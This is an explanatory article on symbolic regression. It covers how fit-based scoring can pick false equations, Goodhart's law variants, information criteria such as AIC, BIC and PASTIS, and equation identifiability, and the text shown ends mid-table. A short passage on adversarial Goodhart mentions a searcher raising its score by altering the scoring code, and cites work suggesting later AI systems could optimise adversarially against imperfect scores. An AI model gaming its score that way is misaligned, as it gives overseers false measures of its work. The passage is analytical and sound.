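# How an equation search scored only by fit to data can select the wrong equation

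## What an equation search is scored on, and how its winner can be wrong

Equation search, or symbolic regression, uses a computer to find a formula that describes a set of measurements. Ordinary curve fitting starts from a form chosen by a person, such as a straight line, and adjusts only its numbers. An equation search looks for the form as well. Johannes Kepler did this by hand when he found his third law of planetary motion in Tycho Brahe's observations. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the automated version to BACON, a project of Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues. Its programs rediscovered the forms of well-known laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. Many successors are now available, and Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) compared 25 of them in *Call for Action*.

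People who run an equation search usually want the true equation, meaning the one that produced the data. The program has no access to that equation, so it gives each candidate a fit score, which measures how closely the candidate matches the observations, and returns the candidates that score best. The true equation often scores well, but so do other formulas, and a false one can score highest for several unrelated reasons, which need different remedies.

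### How the search works

A program stores each candidate as an expression tree. In the tree for x − x³/6, the minus sign sits at the top, with x on one branch and the division of x³ by 6 on the other. If every operator, variable and number counts as a node, that tree has seven nodes, while the tree for sin x has two. PySR, a widely used open-source program, measures complexity by the number of nodes by default.

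The program described in Cranmer (2023), *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, starts from random small formulas, by default 40 populations of 1,000 each. It draws a few formulas from a population, compares their scores and usually picks the best. It copies the winner and changes the copy, either by mutation (for example, changing a plus to a times) or by crossover, which swaps branches of its expression tree with those of another formula. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population rather than the worst, which keeps the population from settling too early on one kind of formula. After many such rounds, the program simplifies its formulas algebraically, refits their constants and copies some of them between populations.

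An equation search proposes the form of a formula, and an inner routine then looks for the constants that make its error smallest. In an example from *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), sin(2x) and sin(3.3x + π) share the form sin(ax + b), and the routine looks for a and b. The error it reaches becomes the form's score. The routine can get stuck because formulas with sines and exponentials have many settings of the constants that are far from the best but that no small adjustment improves. When this happens to a correct form, it gets a bad score and the search discards it. Wang and colleagues refitted discarded candidates more carefully and found that nearly a quarter of them beat the formulas the search had kept, and in extreme cases nearly two-thirds did.

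Better optimisation solves that problem. In the harder cases, the search finds the formula with the best score, but that formula is still not the true one.

### What the scores measure

The commonest score is the mean squared error. For n readings, with yᵢ the value measured at xᵢ and f the candidate, it is

mean squared error = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

The likelihood is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the observed readings if the candidate were true and the noise had a stated form. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, its logarithm is

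log-likelihood = −(n/2) log(2πσ²) − Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / (2σ²)

The candidate appears only in the sum of squares, so the formula with the smallest squared error also has the highest likelihood. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, points out that this holds only if the noise is Gaussian and equally large at every point, and that most programs use squared error regardless. R² rescales the same sum against the spread of the data around their mean ȳ:

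R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect fit has an R² of 1, and a formula that predicts no better than the average of the data has an R² of 0. Aldeia and colleagues used R² to tune most of the 25 programs and then to compare them all.

All three scores depend only on a formula's values at the measured points. Two formulas with the same values at those points get the same scores, even if they have different forms and give different values elsewhere.

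Fit cannot be the only criterion, because a polynomial of degree N − 1 passes exactly through any N points with distinct x values. Programs therefore track complexity too. A formula is on the Pareto front if no other candidate is better on fit or complexity without being worse on the other. PySR returns the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, and the user still needs a rule for choosing among them, usually a penalty on complexity. Desmond objects that the usual rules have no rigorous justification and can radically change the outcome.

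### A pendulum with two equations

The force that pulls a pendulum back towards its resting position is proportional to sin x, where x is the angle from the vertical in radians. Textbook treatments such as *Simple Pendulums in Simple Harmonic motion* (2026) expand the sine as the series x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − … and keep only the first term for small swings. Keeping two terms gives a much better approximation, x − x³/6, which is the rival to the true equation in this example.

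Suppose an experimenter measures the force at angles spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees either side of zero), in units that make the true equation exactly sin x. The instrument adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over that range the two formulas differ by at most about 0.00026, roughly a fortieth of that standard deviation. How many readings would the experimenter need to tell them apart?

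The true equation leaves only noise as its error. The rival leaves noise plus the difference d between the formulas, so on average its squared error is larger by d². Dividing by 2σ² turns that into a gap in log-likelihood:

- The difference is close to the next term of the series, so d ≈ x⁵/120.
- The average of d² over the range is (0.5¹⁰/11)/120² ≈ 6.17 × 10⁻⁹.
- The expected gap per reading is 6.17 × 10⁻⁹ / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 3.08 × 10⁻⁵.
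- An expected gap of 3 takes 3 / (3.08 × 10⁻⁵) readings, or about 97,000.

A gap of 3 means that the data are about 20 times as probable under the true equation as under the rival, which is only decent evidence. That gap is an average, and it varies between experiments with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so even with 97,000 readings the rival scores higher about one time in nine. With 100 readings it scores higher 48% of the time. These figures are optimistic because they fix the rival's coefficients at 1 and −1/6. A real search would adjust both to fit the data, which raises the number of readings needed for an average gap of 3 from 97,000 to about 6 million.

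| Formula | Nodes | Expected squared error between −0.5 and 0.5, noise included | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.000161 | 3 |
| sin x | 2 | 0.000100 | 0.14 |
| x − x³/6 | 7 | 0.000100006 | −1.5 |

Both sin x and its cubic rival have an R² of about 0.9987 here, and the two values differ by less than one part in ten million. The complexity score favours sin x, the true equation, because sine counts as a single node, but only if the user put sine on the list of allowed operations. Otherwise, the cubic is the likely winner.

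At x = 3, where the pendulum stands almost upright, the true force is 0.14. The rival equation gives −1.5, which is about ten times too large and in the wrong direction.

The same problem occurs in actual searches. *Construction of ODE systems from time series data* (2015) reports a polynomial fit to 49 simulated samples of a damped pendulum. The fit returned a linear coefficient of 4.943 and a cubic coefficient of magnitude 0.9639, where the series for the sine gives 4.905 and 0.8175. It had found the rival, with a cubic term about 18% too large. Basiri and Nicholson (2026), in *AutoSINDy*, found that polynomial models of a damped pendulum diverged or lost accuracy on a swing larger than any in the training data. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019), a method given synthetic video of a pendulum recovered the sine in five of ten runs. Another run returned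 the straight-line version, which had a fairly low prediction error but produced a simulated motion that looked quite different from the pendulum's.

Basiri and Nicholson also tested an oscillator whose damping term was its velocity times the cosine of its position. The cosine stays close to 1 when the swings are small, and in 118 of 160 runs their program left it out and used velocity alone. Of those 118 models, 117 still reached an R² above 0.99 on a new trajectory.

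### Three kinds of wrong equation

Scientists call an equation wrong for at least three reasons, and the pendulum rival illustrates only one of them, which is that an equation may be only a good local approximation. New readings between −0.5 and 0.5 would fit the rival as well as they fit the sine. For a clockmaker whose pendulum never swings beyond that range, the rival is hardly wrong.

A formula that fits the noise is worse, because it can fail even within the sampled range. The degree-19 polynomial through 20 of the pendulum readings has zero error on those 20 but predicts the next reading badly, even though that reading was taken at an angle within the same range. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Pseudo-Equation Trap", in which a search accepts a formula that fits noisy data and rejects the true one. It formally defines a pseudo-equation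 as a formula with almost no error on the sample and a large expected error. The degree-19 polynomial meets this definition, but the cubic does not, because its expected error over the sampled range is practically as low as the sine's. The paper also warns of formulas that break down under new conditions. In its own comparison, for example, one genetic search had an error of 0.37 on bacterial growth inside the sampled range and 45 outside it.

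In the remaining case, the equation is correct but the mechanism inferred from it is false. The turning force on a compass needle in a uniform magnetic field is also proportional to the sine of the needle's angle. If a scientist records the angle and force for a needle sealed in a box, a search can return sin x, which is correct at every angle. The scientist could still wrongly conclude that a weight hangs inside the box, and neither more readings nor a wider range of angles would reveal the mistake.

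Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley faced this risk in 1952 with their equations for the nerve impulse. They did not know how sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane of a nerve fibre, so, as *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* recounts, they looked for equations that described the membrane's conductance accurately and were simple enough to calculate with. The equations reproduced the impulse and how it travels, but Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) cautioned in *A quantitative description of membrane current* that their experiments were unlikely to reveal the molecular events with certainty. According to a passage quoted in *Hodgkin&Huxley's empirical description*, they held that the equations' success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism". None of their papers mentions ion channels, the structures that carry the current. Later researchers established that these exist, as *The crucial decade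 that ion channels were proven to exist* describes.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general principle behind much of this is Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people start using it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In an equation search, the measure is the fit score and the goal is the true equation.

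*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways that optimising a measure breaks its connection with the goal. The paper is about regulators and metrics in general, so matching its variants to the errors of equation searches is an interpretation, and the match is closer for some variants than others.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. If the measure equals the goal plus random noise, the highest scorer probably does well on the goal but also has some luck. A close counterpart in equation search is a formula that wins because the noise happened to make it fit best, as the pendulum rival does in 48% of experiments with 100 readings. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

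Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held under ordinary conditions fails under extreme ones. One example in the original account could describe the pendulum, in which a modeller assumes a low-degree polynomial because the higher terms are small in the observed region. In an equation search, the counterpart is failure outside the sampled range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. In the original account, however, the selection itself pushes the system into the extreme region. An equation search does not change the sampled angles, and the formula fails only when the user later applies it at x = 3.

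In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a system and the action breaks the relationship they were relying on. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who places windmills according to a model of wind speed but forgets that windmills slow the wind. Similarly, an equation can fit the observations but fail under intervention. If a frictionless pendulum is released from an angle of 0.5, conservation of energy ties its speed to its angle, so a formula can give the size of the force from the speed alone and match every observation. If someone then holds the pendulum still at 0.3, the speed is zero and the formula gives 0.48, the force at the turning point, but the actual force is 0.30. The match to causal Goodhart is looser here because a search only selects among formulas, and Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal variant for actual interventions. They classify mistakes about causes that affect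 only selection as regressional or extremal.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. Neither the data nor random mutation of formulas has goals; King remarks that the physical world is not trying to deceive the experimenter. The agent would have to be a searcher that can raise its score without finding a better formula, for instance by altering the scoring code. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied the same four variants to AI models optimised against an imperfect score. It describes its own models as too weak for adversarial strategies, but calls it plausible that later systems would manage them.

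### When more optimisation makes things worse

Goodhart's law is a tendency, and optimising an imperfect measure often works well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang asked when it stops working. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and for most of their results they assume that G and ξ are independent. They then examine the candidates with the highest M. Whether optimising M works depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, that is, on how often very large values occur.

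If the goal G and the discrepancy ξ are both normally distributed, very large discrepancies are rare. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates falls towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving. If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy has an exponential tail, the goal improves up to a point and then levels off. If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, which makes large values much more common, the goal first improves and then drops back to what a random choice would have given. If both follow power laws, the measure remains excellent when the goal has the thicker tail but can become harmful when the discrepancy does.

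They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when the discrepancy between measure and goal is thick-tailed. If the two have a correlation of 0.99, one should not select more narrowly than the top 14% of candidates. Safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. An equation search is more selective still, keeping a handful of formulas out of many thousands.

It is hard to say whether those limits apply to equation searches. They assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is doubtful here because an elaborate formula can match noise more closely than a simple one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. In the normally distributed case, the goal still rose with the measure, provided that the goal varied more than the discrepancy. In an example with an exponentially distributed goal and a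 heavy-tailed discrepancy that depended on it, stricter selection drove the goal to its minimum, and did so faster when the discrepancy's tail was lighter. The thickness of the tail therefore does not by itself determine whether stricter selection helps or harms the goal.

The choice of goal also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest using accuracy on the sample as the measure and accuracy on unseen data as the goal. This choice covers fits to noise, but the pendulum rival would count as a success because it predicts unseen readings from the same range almost perfectly. Even for fits to noise, one would have to know how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed across the formulas a search visits. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave the equivalent question open for machine-learning models in general.

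## Why the best score in a large search is inflated, and what the standard criteria correct

For one simple kind of search, we can calculate exactly how much a formula's score overstates its merit. The program starts with the true equation, such as sin x for the pendulum, and may add terms from a fixed list, for example a multiple of x² or cos 5x. None of these terms belongs in the equation, but every one improves the fit because the program can set its coefficient to fit the noise.

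### What a useless term adds to the score

Suppose that reading i contains independent Gaussian noise eᵢ with standard deviation σ, and that the useless term has the value xᵢ there. Suppose also that the term is uncorrelated with whatever the equation already contains. Least squares then gives it the coefficient

b = Σ xᵢeᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

which is hardly ever exactly zero. Adding the term lowers the sum of squared errors by (Σ xᵢeᵢ)² / Σ xᵢ². Since Σ xᵢeᵢ is normally distributed with variance σ² Σ xᵢ², that reduction equals σ²Z², where Z is a standard normal variable. The log-likelihood contains the sum of squares divided by 2σ², so

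gain in log-likelihood = Z²/2

Z² is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The gain in score is half of Z², so it averages ½. This result does not depend on the number of readings. With more data, the coefficient b shrinks, but the gain does not.

On fresh readings taken at the same points, the term lowers the expected log-likelihood by the same Z²/2, because its coefficient was fitted to the old noise. On average, a useless constant therefore raises the log-likelihood by ½ on the sample and lowers it by ½ on new data, a gap of 1. The gap is the same for constants that belong in the equation, because the program estimates those from noisy data too.

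The statistician Hirotugu Akaike built his criterion, AIC, on this correction. With L the highest likelihood that a formula reaches and k the number of constants fitted to the data,

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

and the formula with the lowest value wins. Dividing by −2 gives log L − k, so each constant costs one unit of log-likelihood. A useless term gains ½ on average and costs 1, which means that AIC usually rejects it. But it gets in whenever Z²/2 is greater than 1, and that happens with probability 0.157. As Gerardos and Ronceray (2025), in *Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics*, point out, this probability does not fall as the data grow.

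### The best of a hundred useless terms

A 0.157 chance of accepting a useless term may be tolerable when there is only one. If the list holds 100 independent useless terms, the probability that AIC rejects them all is 0.843¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100 million. On average, it accepts about 16.

The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, charges more:

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

where n is the number of readings. In units of log-likelihood, each constant costs ½ log n, which is 3.45 for 1,000 readings. One useless term passes with probability 0.0086. That looks safe, but the probability that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.9914¹⁰⁰, or about 0.58.

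The same reasoning gives the whole distribution of the best gain among m independent useless terms:

probability that the best gain is below z = erf(√z)ᵐ

Here erf is the error function, which is used to write normal probabilities. The median gain is 0.23 for a single term and 3.65 for the best of 100. The winning term scores higher only because the program kept the largest of 100 scores, and it is no better than the others. This is regressional Goodhart. Particle physicists call it the look-elsewhere effect when they scan many energies for a new signal.

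The half-chi-squared result is exact when the noise is Gaussian and its size is known, and a theorem by Samuel Wilks extends it approximately to other models when the sample is large. The theorem covers a term whose only free constant is its coefficient. A term such as c sin(ax) with a free a is a family of terms, one for each value of a, so its best gain is larger than half a chi-squared variable. Equation searches routinely produce such terms, and the figures above are too low for them.

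A hundred copies of one useless term offer only one chance of error, so overlap among the useless terms makes a mistake less likely, and 0.58 is the highest probability of a mistake with BIC here. Overlap with a term that belongs in the equation is more dangerous, because the useless term can take that term's place. *Assessing Variable Importance for Best Subset Selection* simulated 10,000 regressions with 1,000 observations each. When the variables were independent, the chi-squared approximation gave the right rate of false positives. When they had a correlation of 0.9, the rate was much too high for tests based on BIC and slightly too high for those based on AIC.

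AIC's weakness appears even in practical work with far shorter lists of candidates. *The LMSz method* describes a procedure that draws growth charts for children with rare genetic disorders and chooses how many coefficients each curve needs. On random normal data with no pattern, AIC kept the correct empty model 53% of the time and BIC 97%. Four independent chances to add a useless constant would be enough to lower AIC's rate to about 50%.

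### What each criterion was designed to find

AIC estimates a formula's Kullback–Leibler discrepancy, up to a constant that is the same for every candidate. This discrepancy measures how far the probabilities that the formula assigns to possible data are from the real ones, so a formula with a low discrepancy predicts new data from the same source well. Akaike was not trying to recover the true form. *An investigation into in‐sample and out‐of‐sample model selection for nonstationary autoregressive models* lists two known failings of AIC as a way to find the correct model: it tends to pick models that are too complex in small samples, and it does not settle on the true model in large ones.

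BIC comes from a different question, namely how probable each formula is given the data. For a formula m with constants θ and data D, Bayes' theorem gives

p(m | D) = p(m) × ∫ p(D | m, θ) p(θ | m) dθ / p(D)

The term p(m) is the formula's probability before anyone saw the data. The integral averages the likelihood over all the values that the constants might have had, where AIC starts from the best value alone. A flexible formula may fit superbly for one narrow range of its constants and badly everywhere else, so its average is low. With n readings, the width of the good range shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Each constant therefore divides the average by about √n, and the logarithm of √n is the ½ log n in BIC. Leaving out terms that do not grow with the data,

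−log p(m | D) ≈ BIC/2 − log p(m) + constant

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, argue that equation searches should use this probability as their score. Its main attraction is consistency, meaning that if the true formula is on the list and its prior probability is not zero, the probability of selecting it approaches one as the amount of data grows. With a finite sample, however, no method can find the true formula once the noise exceeds a certain level. They also show that choosing by squared error alone would be justified only by a prior that multiplies a formula's probability by √n for every constant it contains, where n is the number of readings. With 1,000 readings, that prior favours each extra constant by about 32 to 1 before looking at the data. PySR takes complexity into account, but with its default settings it still returned an elaborate formula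 every time they gave it a constant plus noise.

Description length starts from yet another aim, which is to transmit the data in as few symbols as possible. The sender states a formula and then the errors that it leaves, so that the receiver can rebuild every reading. A formula that is too simple leaves large errors to transmit, and one that is too elaborate takes long to state. Desmond measures both parts in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms:

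description length = −log L + q log s + Σ log cⱼ + Σ (½ log Iᵢ + log |θᵢ|) − (k/2) log 3

The first term is the number of nats needed to encode the errors. The expression tree has q nodes filled from s different symbols, which allows sᑫ arrangements, so specifying one takes q log s nats. The cⱼ are whole numbers that appear in the formula. The remaining terms are the nats needed to encode the k fitted constants θᵢ. Iᵢ measures how sharply the likelihood drops when θᵢ changes, which determines how many digits of θᵢ are worth sending. Iᵢ grows in proportion to n, so each constant takes ½ log n nats plus an amount that does not depend on n, much as in BIC. Desmond shows that the whole expression is effectively a Bayesian probability with a particular prior that makes formulas less probable as their trees grow.

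For the pendulum, sin x has two nodes drawn from two symbols, so it takes 1.4 nats to state. The rival x − x³/6 has seven nodes and takes 7 log 5 + log 3 + log 6, or 14.2 nats, if numbers count as a fifth symbol beside minus, division, power and x. The difference of 12.8 nats favors sin x by odds of about 350,000 to 1 before any data are considered. Like the node count, this difference depends on which operations the user allows.

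### A penalty for the size of the library

Neither AIC nor BIC includes the number of formulas the program tried. Gerardos and Ronceray designed a criterion that does, called PASTIS (Parsimonious Stochastic Inference). They study systems that random forces keep disturbing, such as a particle in a fluid or a set of competing species. They look for the systematic part of the motion, written as a weighted sum of functions from a library. A library of n₀ functions allows 2^n₀ possible combinations of functions.

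The derivation begins with the true equation and everything that differs from it by one useless term. Each of those competitors gains half a chi-squared variable in log-likelihood. What decides whether the true equation wins is the largest gain among them, so Gerardos and Ronceray turned to extreme-value statistics, the theory of the largest of many random quantities. For a large library, they find that the largest gain is roughly log n₀ plus a random amount whose distribution does not depend on n₀. Any fixed penalty per term, such as AIC's, will therefore fail once the library is big enough. They charge each term

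penalty = log(n₀/p)

where p is the probability of accepting a useless term that the user is willing to risk. They set it to 0.001.

This works because the probability that half a chi-squared variable exceeds z is less than e⁻ᶻ. When z = log(n₀/p), e⁻ᶻ equals p/n₀, and summing that over at most n₀ useless terms gives at most p. This is the Bonferroni correction. Gerardos and Ronceray assume independent terms to get the exact distribution, but the upper limit only requires adding probabilities, so it also holds when the useless terms are correlated.

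In the example with 100 useless terms, the penalty is log(100/0.001), or 11.5. One useless term passes with probability 0.0000016, and at least one of the 100 passes with probability 0.00016. That is about six times stricter than the 0.001 requested, because the approximations behind the formula all err towards leaving terms out. (The approximation log n₀ is itself generous. It puts the median of the best gain among 100 terms at 4.97, where the exact value is 3.65.)

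A stricter criterion also makes it harder for true terms to enter the equation. The last column below gives the number of readings at which the criterion has an even chance of keeping a true term whose typical size is one tenth of the noise.

| Criterion | Penalty per constant with 1,000 readings | Chance of accepting one useless term | Chance of accepting at least one of 100 | Readings for an even chance of keeping a weak true term |
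|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1 | 0.157 | practically 1 | 200 |
| BIC | 3.45 | 0.0086 | 0.58 | 650 |
| PASTIS, p = 0.001 | 11.5 | 0.0000016 | 0.00016 | 2,300 |

Gerardos and Ronceray tested PASTIS on simulated data from four systems: the Lorenz equations (a chaotic model) with added noise, a ten-dimensional linear system, an ecosystem of interacting species, and a pair of chemicals that react and diffuse. They counted a run as a success only if the program selected exactly the right set of terms. With enough data, PASTIS succeeded in nearly every run. AIC failed systematically, as did cross-validation, which fits the equation on part of the data and scores it on the rest. BIC reached the same success rate much more slowly as the amount of data grew. SINDy, a popular method that repeatedly drops terms with small coefficients, did well when the random forces were weak but badly when they were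 strong.

Most of the curves in that comparison average 48 runs, too few to confirm a failure rate of one in a thousand. Even with no failures in 48 runs, the true rate could be as high as 6%. The comparison with BIC also depends on Gerardos and Ronceray's use of the recording's total duration in the formula, where textbooks use the number of readings. They have a good reason, since measuring the same trajectory more often adds little information about the forces. But in their ten-dimensional system, with a duration of 10,000 and a million readings, this choice lowers the penalty from 6.9 to 4.6. With 91 useless terms in the library, the independent-terms formula then gives BIC a failure rate of about 20%, compared with about 2% for the textbook version.

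When PASTIS failed, it was usually because a wrong equation with the same number of terms had a higher likelihood than the true one. No penalty on the number of terms can correct that.

Whether PASTIS accepts a term also depends on the size of the library. A term that raises the log-likelihood by 10 is accepted from a library of 10 terms, where the penalty is 9.2, but rejected from a library of 100. The penalty is reasonably higher for a larger library because more terms give more chances for a lucky fit. For the same reason, n₀ has to include everything the researcher tried. If someone runs five libraries and reports the best result, but n₀ covers only one of them, the penalty is too small.

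If the library lacks the true terms, the selected equation will be false. Gerardos and Ronceray tested this case with the force −x/(1 − x²)² and a library of powers of x up to the twentieth. PASTIS chose a polynomial with fewer terms than the other methods did. This polynomial is a convenient summary of the force but does not have its true form. Its prediction error was competitive, although BIC predicted slightly better for recordings of intermediate length.

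An open-ended equation search has no fixed library, since it can always nest one function inside another. Description length handles this better because its q log s term is the logarithm of the number of arrangements of the same size, so it penalizes the number of alternatives just as log n₀ does. An extended version of BIC does something similar for libraries by adding the logarithm of the number of possible subsets of a given size, multiplied by a user-set factor.

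PASTIS also lacks the consistency that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo demand. With p fixed, a small risk of including a useless term remains however much data there is, whereas BIC's penalty keeps growing with the data. For a library of 100 terms, though, BIC's penalty would match that of PASTIS only at 10 billion readings. Gerardos and Ronceray suggest that p could vary with the amount of data, which would let the method converge.

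### When a false equation predicts better

So far, the error to avoid has been including a useless term, but for someone who wants predictions, leaving out a term that belongs can be the right decision. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) gives the calculation for linear regression.

Suppose that the true equation contains the term βx, uncorrelated with its other terms. A forecaster who leaves it out makes an average squared error of β²E[x²] on that account, where E[x²] is the average of x². A forecaster who keeps it has to estimate β from n noisy readings. The estimate has a variance of σ²/(nE[x²]), which adds σ²/n to the average squared error of the predictions. Leaving the term out is better when β²E[x²] is less than σ²/n, or

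nβ²E[x²] < σ²

With n = 50, β = 0.1, E[x²] = 1 and σ = 1, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1. Omitting the true term adds 0.01 to the expected squared prediction error, while estimating it adds 0.02, so the false equation predicts better. The advantage is small, about 1% of the total squared error, and it disappears at 100 readings. A search that ranks formulas by how well they predict would still, on average, correctly place the false one above the true one.

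AIC breaks even at this same point, because a true term raises the log-likelihood by nβ²E[x²]/(2σ²) + ½ on average, which equals AIC's penalty of 1 when nβ²E[x²] = σ². At 50 readings AIC keeps the true term only 26% of the time. Stricter criteria still omit the term long after it has become useful. Between 100 and about 2,300 readings, including it would improve predictions, but PASTIS usually leaves it out. The same penalty cannot give both the best protection against useless terms and the best predictions.

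Shmueli's general version covers several omitted terms at once and includes only the part of their contribution that the remaining terms cannot reproduce. False, shorter equations therefore do best when the data are noisy or few, the omitted coefficients are small, or the variables are strongly correlated or cover a narrow range. The range has a large effect in the pendulum example. For swings of up to 0.5 radians and noise of 0.01, a straight line with a fitted slope predicts better than a line plus a cubic term only if there are fewer than about 10 readings. For swings of up to 0.2 radians, the straight line predicts better with up to about 2,500 readings.

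More data eventually fix that problem, but they don't help if the program has only an imprecise measurement of the variable that matters. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) considers an outcome that depends on a hidden state, such as a patient's true health, when the researcher has only test results. The function that best predicts the outcome from the test results differs from the one that links the outcome to the patient's health, and the complicated features of the true relationship can shrink more than its linear trend. For example, if the state and the measurement are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.7, the linear part of the relationship keeps 70% of its size and a pure third-degree part keeps 0.7³, or 34%. A search with unlimited data would then find the flattened curve, because it gives the best predictions from the measurement.

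A model that predicts better is sometimes also closer to the truth. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) simulated many regression models and compared how well each one predicted new data with how accurately it recovered a causal effect. When the models shared the same correct assumptions about what causes what, those that predicted better almost always recovered the effect more accurately. The relationship was inconsistent among models that shared incorrect causal assumptions, and better prediction sometimes came with a worse estimate. An equation search usually starts with no causal assumptions, so there is no guarantee that an equation that predicts better is also closer to the truth.

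### Whether simplicity is a sign of truth

Every criterion above prefers the simpler formula when the fit is equal, but this does not by itself show that simple equations are more likely to be true. Philosophers traditionally held that data cannot settle the form of a curve, and that the choice rests on prior probabilities, background theory or simplicity itself. Forster and Sober (1994) argued in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…* that Akaike's result changes this.

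The argument compares families of curves, such as all straight lines or all parabolas, by how well the member that best fits one set of data would predict another set from the same source. The parabolas include the straight lines, so the best parabola always fits the first set at least as well as the best line, but some of that advantage comes from fitting noise. Akaike's log L − k estimates how well each family would predict new data on average. It subtracts k, the number of adjustable constants, because k measures how much the fit to the first set is inflated. On this account, preferring simplicity doesn't require believing that the universe is simple, because the data provide an estimate of which family will predict better. Forster and Sober thought that the result also explains why scientists value unified theories and distrust ad hoc ones.

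Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, accepts Akaike's mathematics but disputes the lesson drawn from it about simplicity. Akaike derived his penalty by assuming a certain kind of noise, a large sample, and a true distribution that lies within the family under test. He did not assume that nature is simple. The term k looks like a reward for simplicity but is a correction for overfitting, and it applies only where those assumptions hold. Forster and Sober extended the lesson to the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy. Norton thinks this goes too far because the case for Copernicus does not essentially depend on noise in the observations.

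Norton also thinks that predictive accuracy is too modest a goal, because a false account can achieve it. The Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone correctly predicted that a barren season would follow every fertile one. Shmueli's example is Ptolemaic astronomy, which navigators used until recently. Norton maintains that AIC is really a method for finding the truth, since it rests on the assumption that the true distribution is in the family and is used to find the member closest to it. This is compatible with the finding that AIC lets in 16 useless terms out of 100, because those terms have small coefficients, so the probabilities that the formula assigns to the data are close to the true ones. But the formula's form is still wrong, and someone running an equation search wants the right form.

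Other defences of simplicity make stronger claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* includes among them the claim that nature is simple. A more careful argument is that the probabilities of infinitely many formulas must add up to one, so beyond some level of complexity each formula must be very improbable. This is correct, but it doesn't determine how much probability the few simple formulas have in total compared with the many complex ones, so someone can accept it and still think the true equation is probably complicated.

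Simplicity also depends on notation. Suppose that the experimenter has a spring whose force really is x − x³/6, and measures it over the same range and with the same noise as the pendulum. The description length of sin x is still 12.8 nats shorter, because mathematicians gave the sine its own symbol, so the criterion selects the sine, which is now the false equation. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo are right that enough data will outweigh any such preference. But the data now favour the cubic by the same tiny margin per reading as they favoured the sine before, so it would take about 414,000 readings to overturn the choice.

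## When the data cannot single out one equation

In the examples so far, more readings would eventually have separated the true equation from its rival, although the pendulum would have needed a great many. But for some recordings, two different equations have the same error at every point, so repeating the measurement or removing all the noise does not help. An equation is identifiable from a recording if no other equation in the candidate set could have produced that recording.

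### One wave that solves two equations

The Korteweg–de Vries equation describes waves in shallow water. If w is the height of the wave at position x and time t, and subscripts stand for derivatives, the equation is

wₜ + 6wwₓ + wₓₓₓ = 0

One of its solutions is a soliton, a single hump that travels without changing shape:

w(t, x) = (c/2) sech²(½√c (x − ct))

The hump has height c/2 and moves at speed c, so it also solves the transport equation, wₜ + cwₓ = 0, which describes any shape that moves at speed c. For this hump, 6wwₓ + wₓₓₓ equals cwₓ at every point, so a program can replace one expression with the other without changing the fit. Any mixture of the two, such as half of each, fits equally well. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) takes this example from earlier work by Samuel Rudy and colleagues.

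A complexity penalty makes the problem worse because the transport equation is shorter. AIC, BIC and description length would all select it, and more data from the same wave would never change that.

A recording of a taller wave would. A soliton of height 0.5 travels at speed 1 and one of height 1 at speed 2, so a transport equation with c fixed at 1 fails on the second wave, while the Korteweg–de Vries equation fits both. But even recordings of every possible single soliton would leave a rival. In each of them (wₓₓ + 3w²)/w equals the wave's speed, so the equation

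wₜ = −wₓ(wₓₓ + 3w²)/w

fits them all exactly. To rule it out, the experimenter has to record two solitons colliding, because that ratio is then no longer the same everywhere.

### When one recording is enough

Scholl and colleagues work out when a single exact recording determines its equation. Suppose that the program is looking for uₜ = F(g), where g is a list of quantities such as u, uₓ and uₓₓ. If F fits, and H is a function that equals zero at every recorded value of g, then F + H fits too. Conversely, if two functions both fit, their difference is zero at all the recorded values. The equation is therefore unique exactly when the set of candidates contains no such H apart from zero itself. What this requires of the data depends on the set:

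| Functions F that the search allows | Condition for a unique equation | Strength of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No weighted sum of the quantities in g is zero throughout the recording | Necessary and sufficient |
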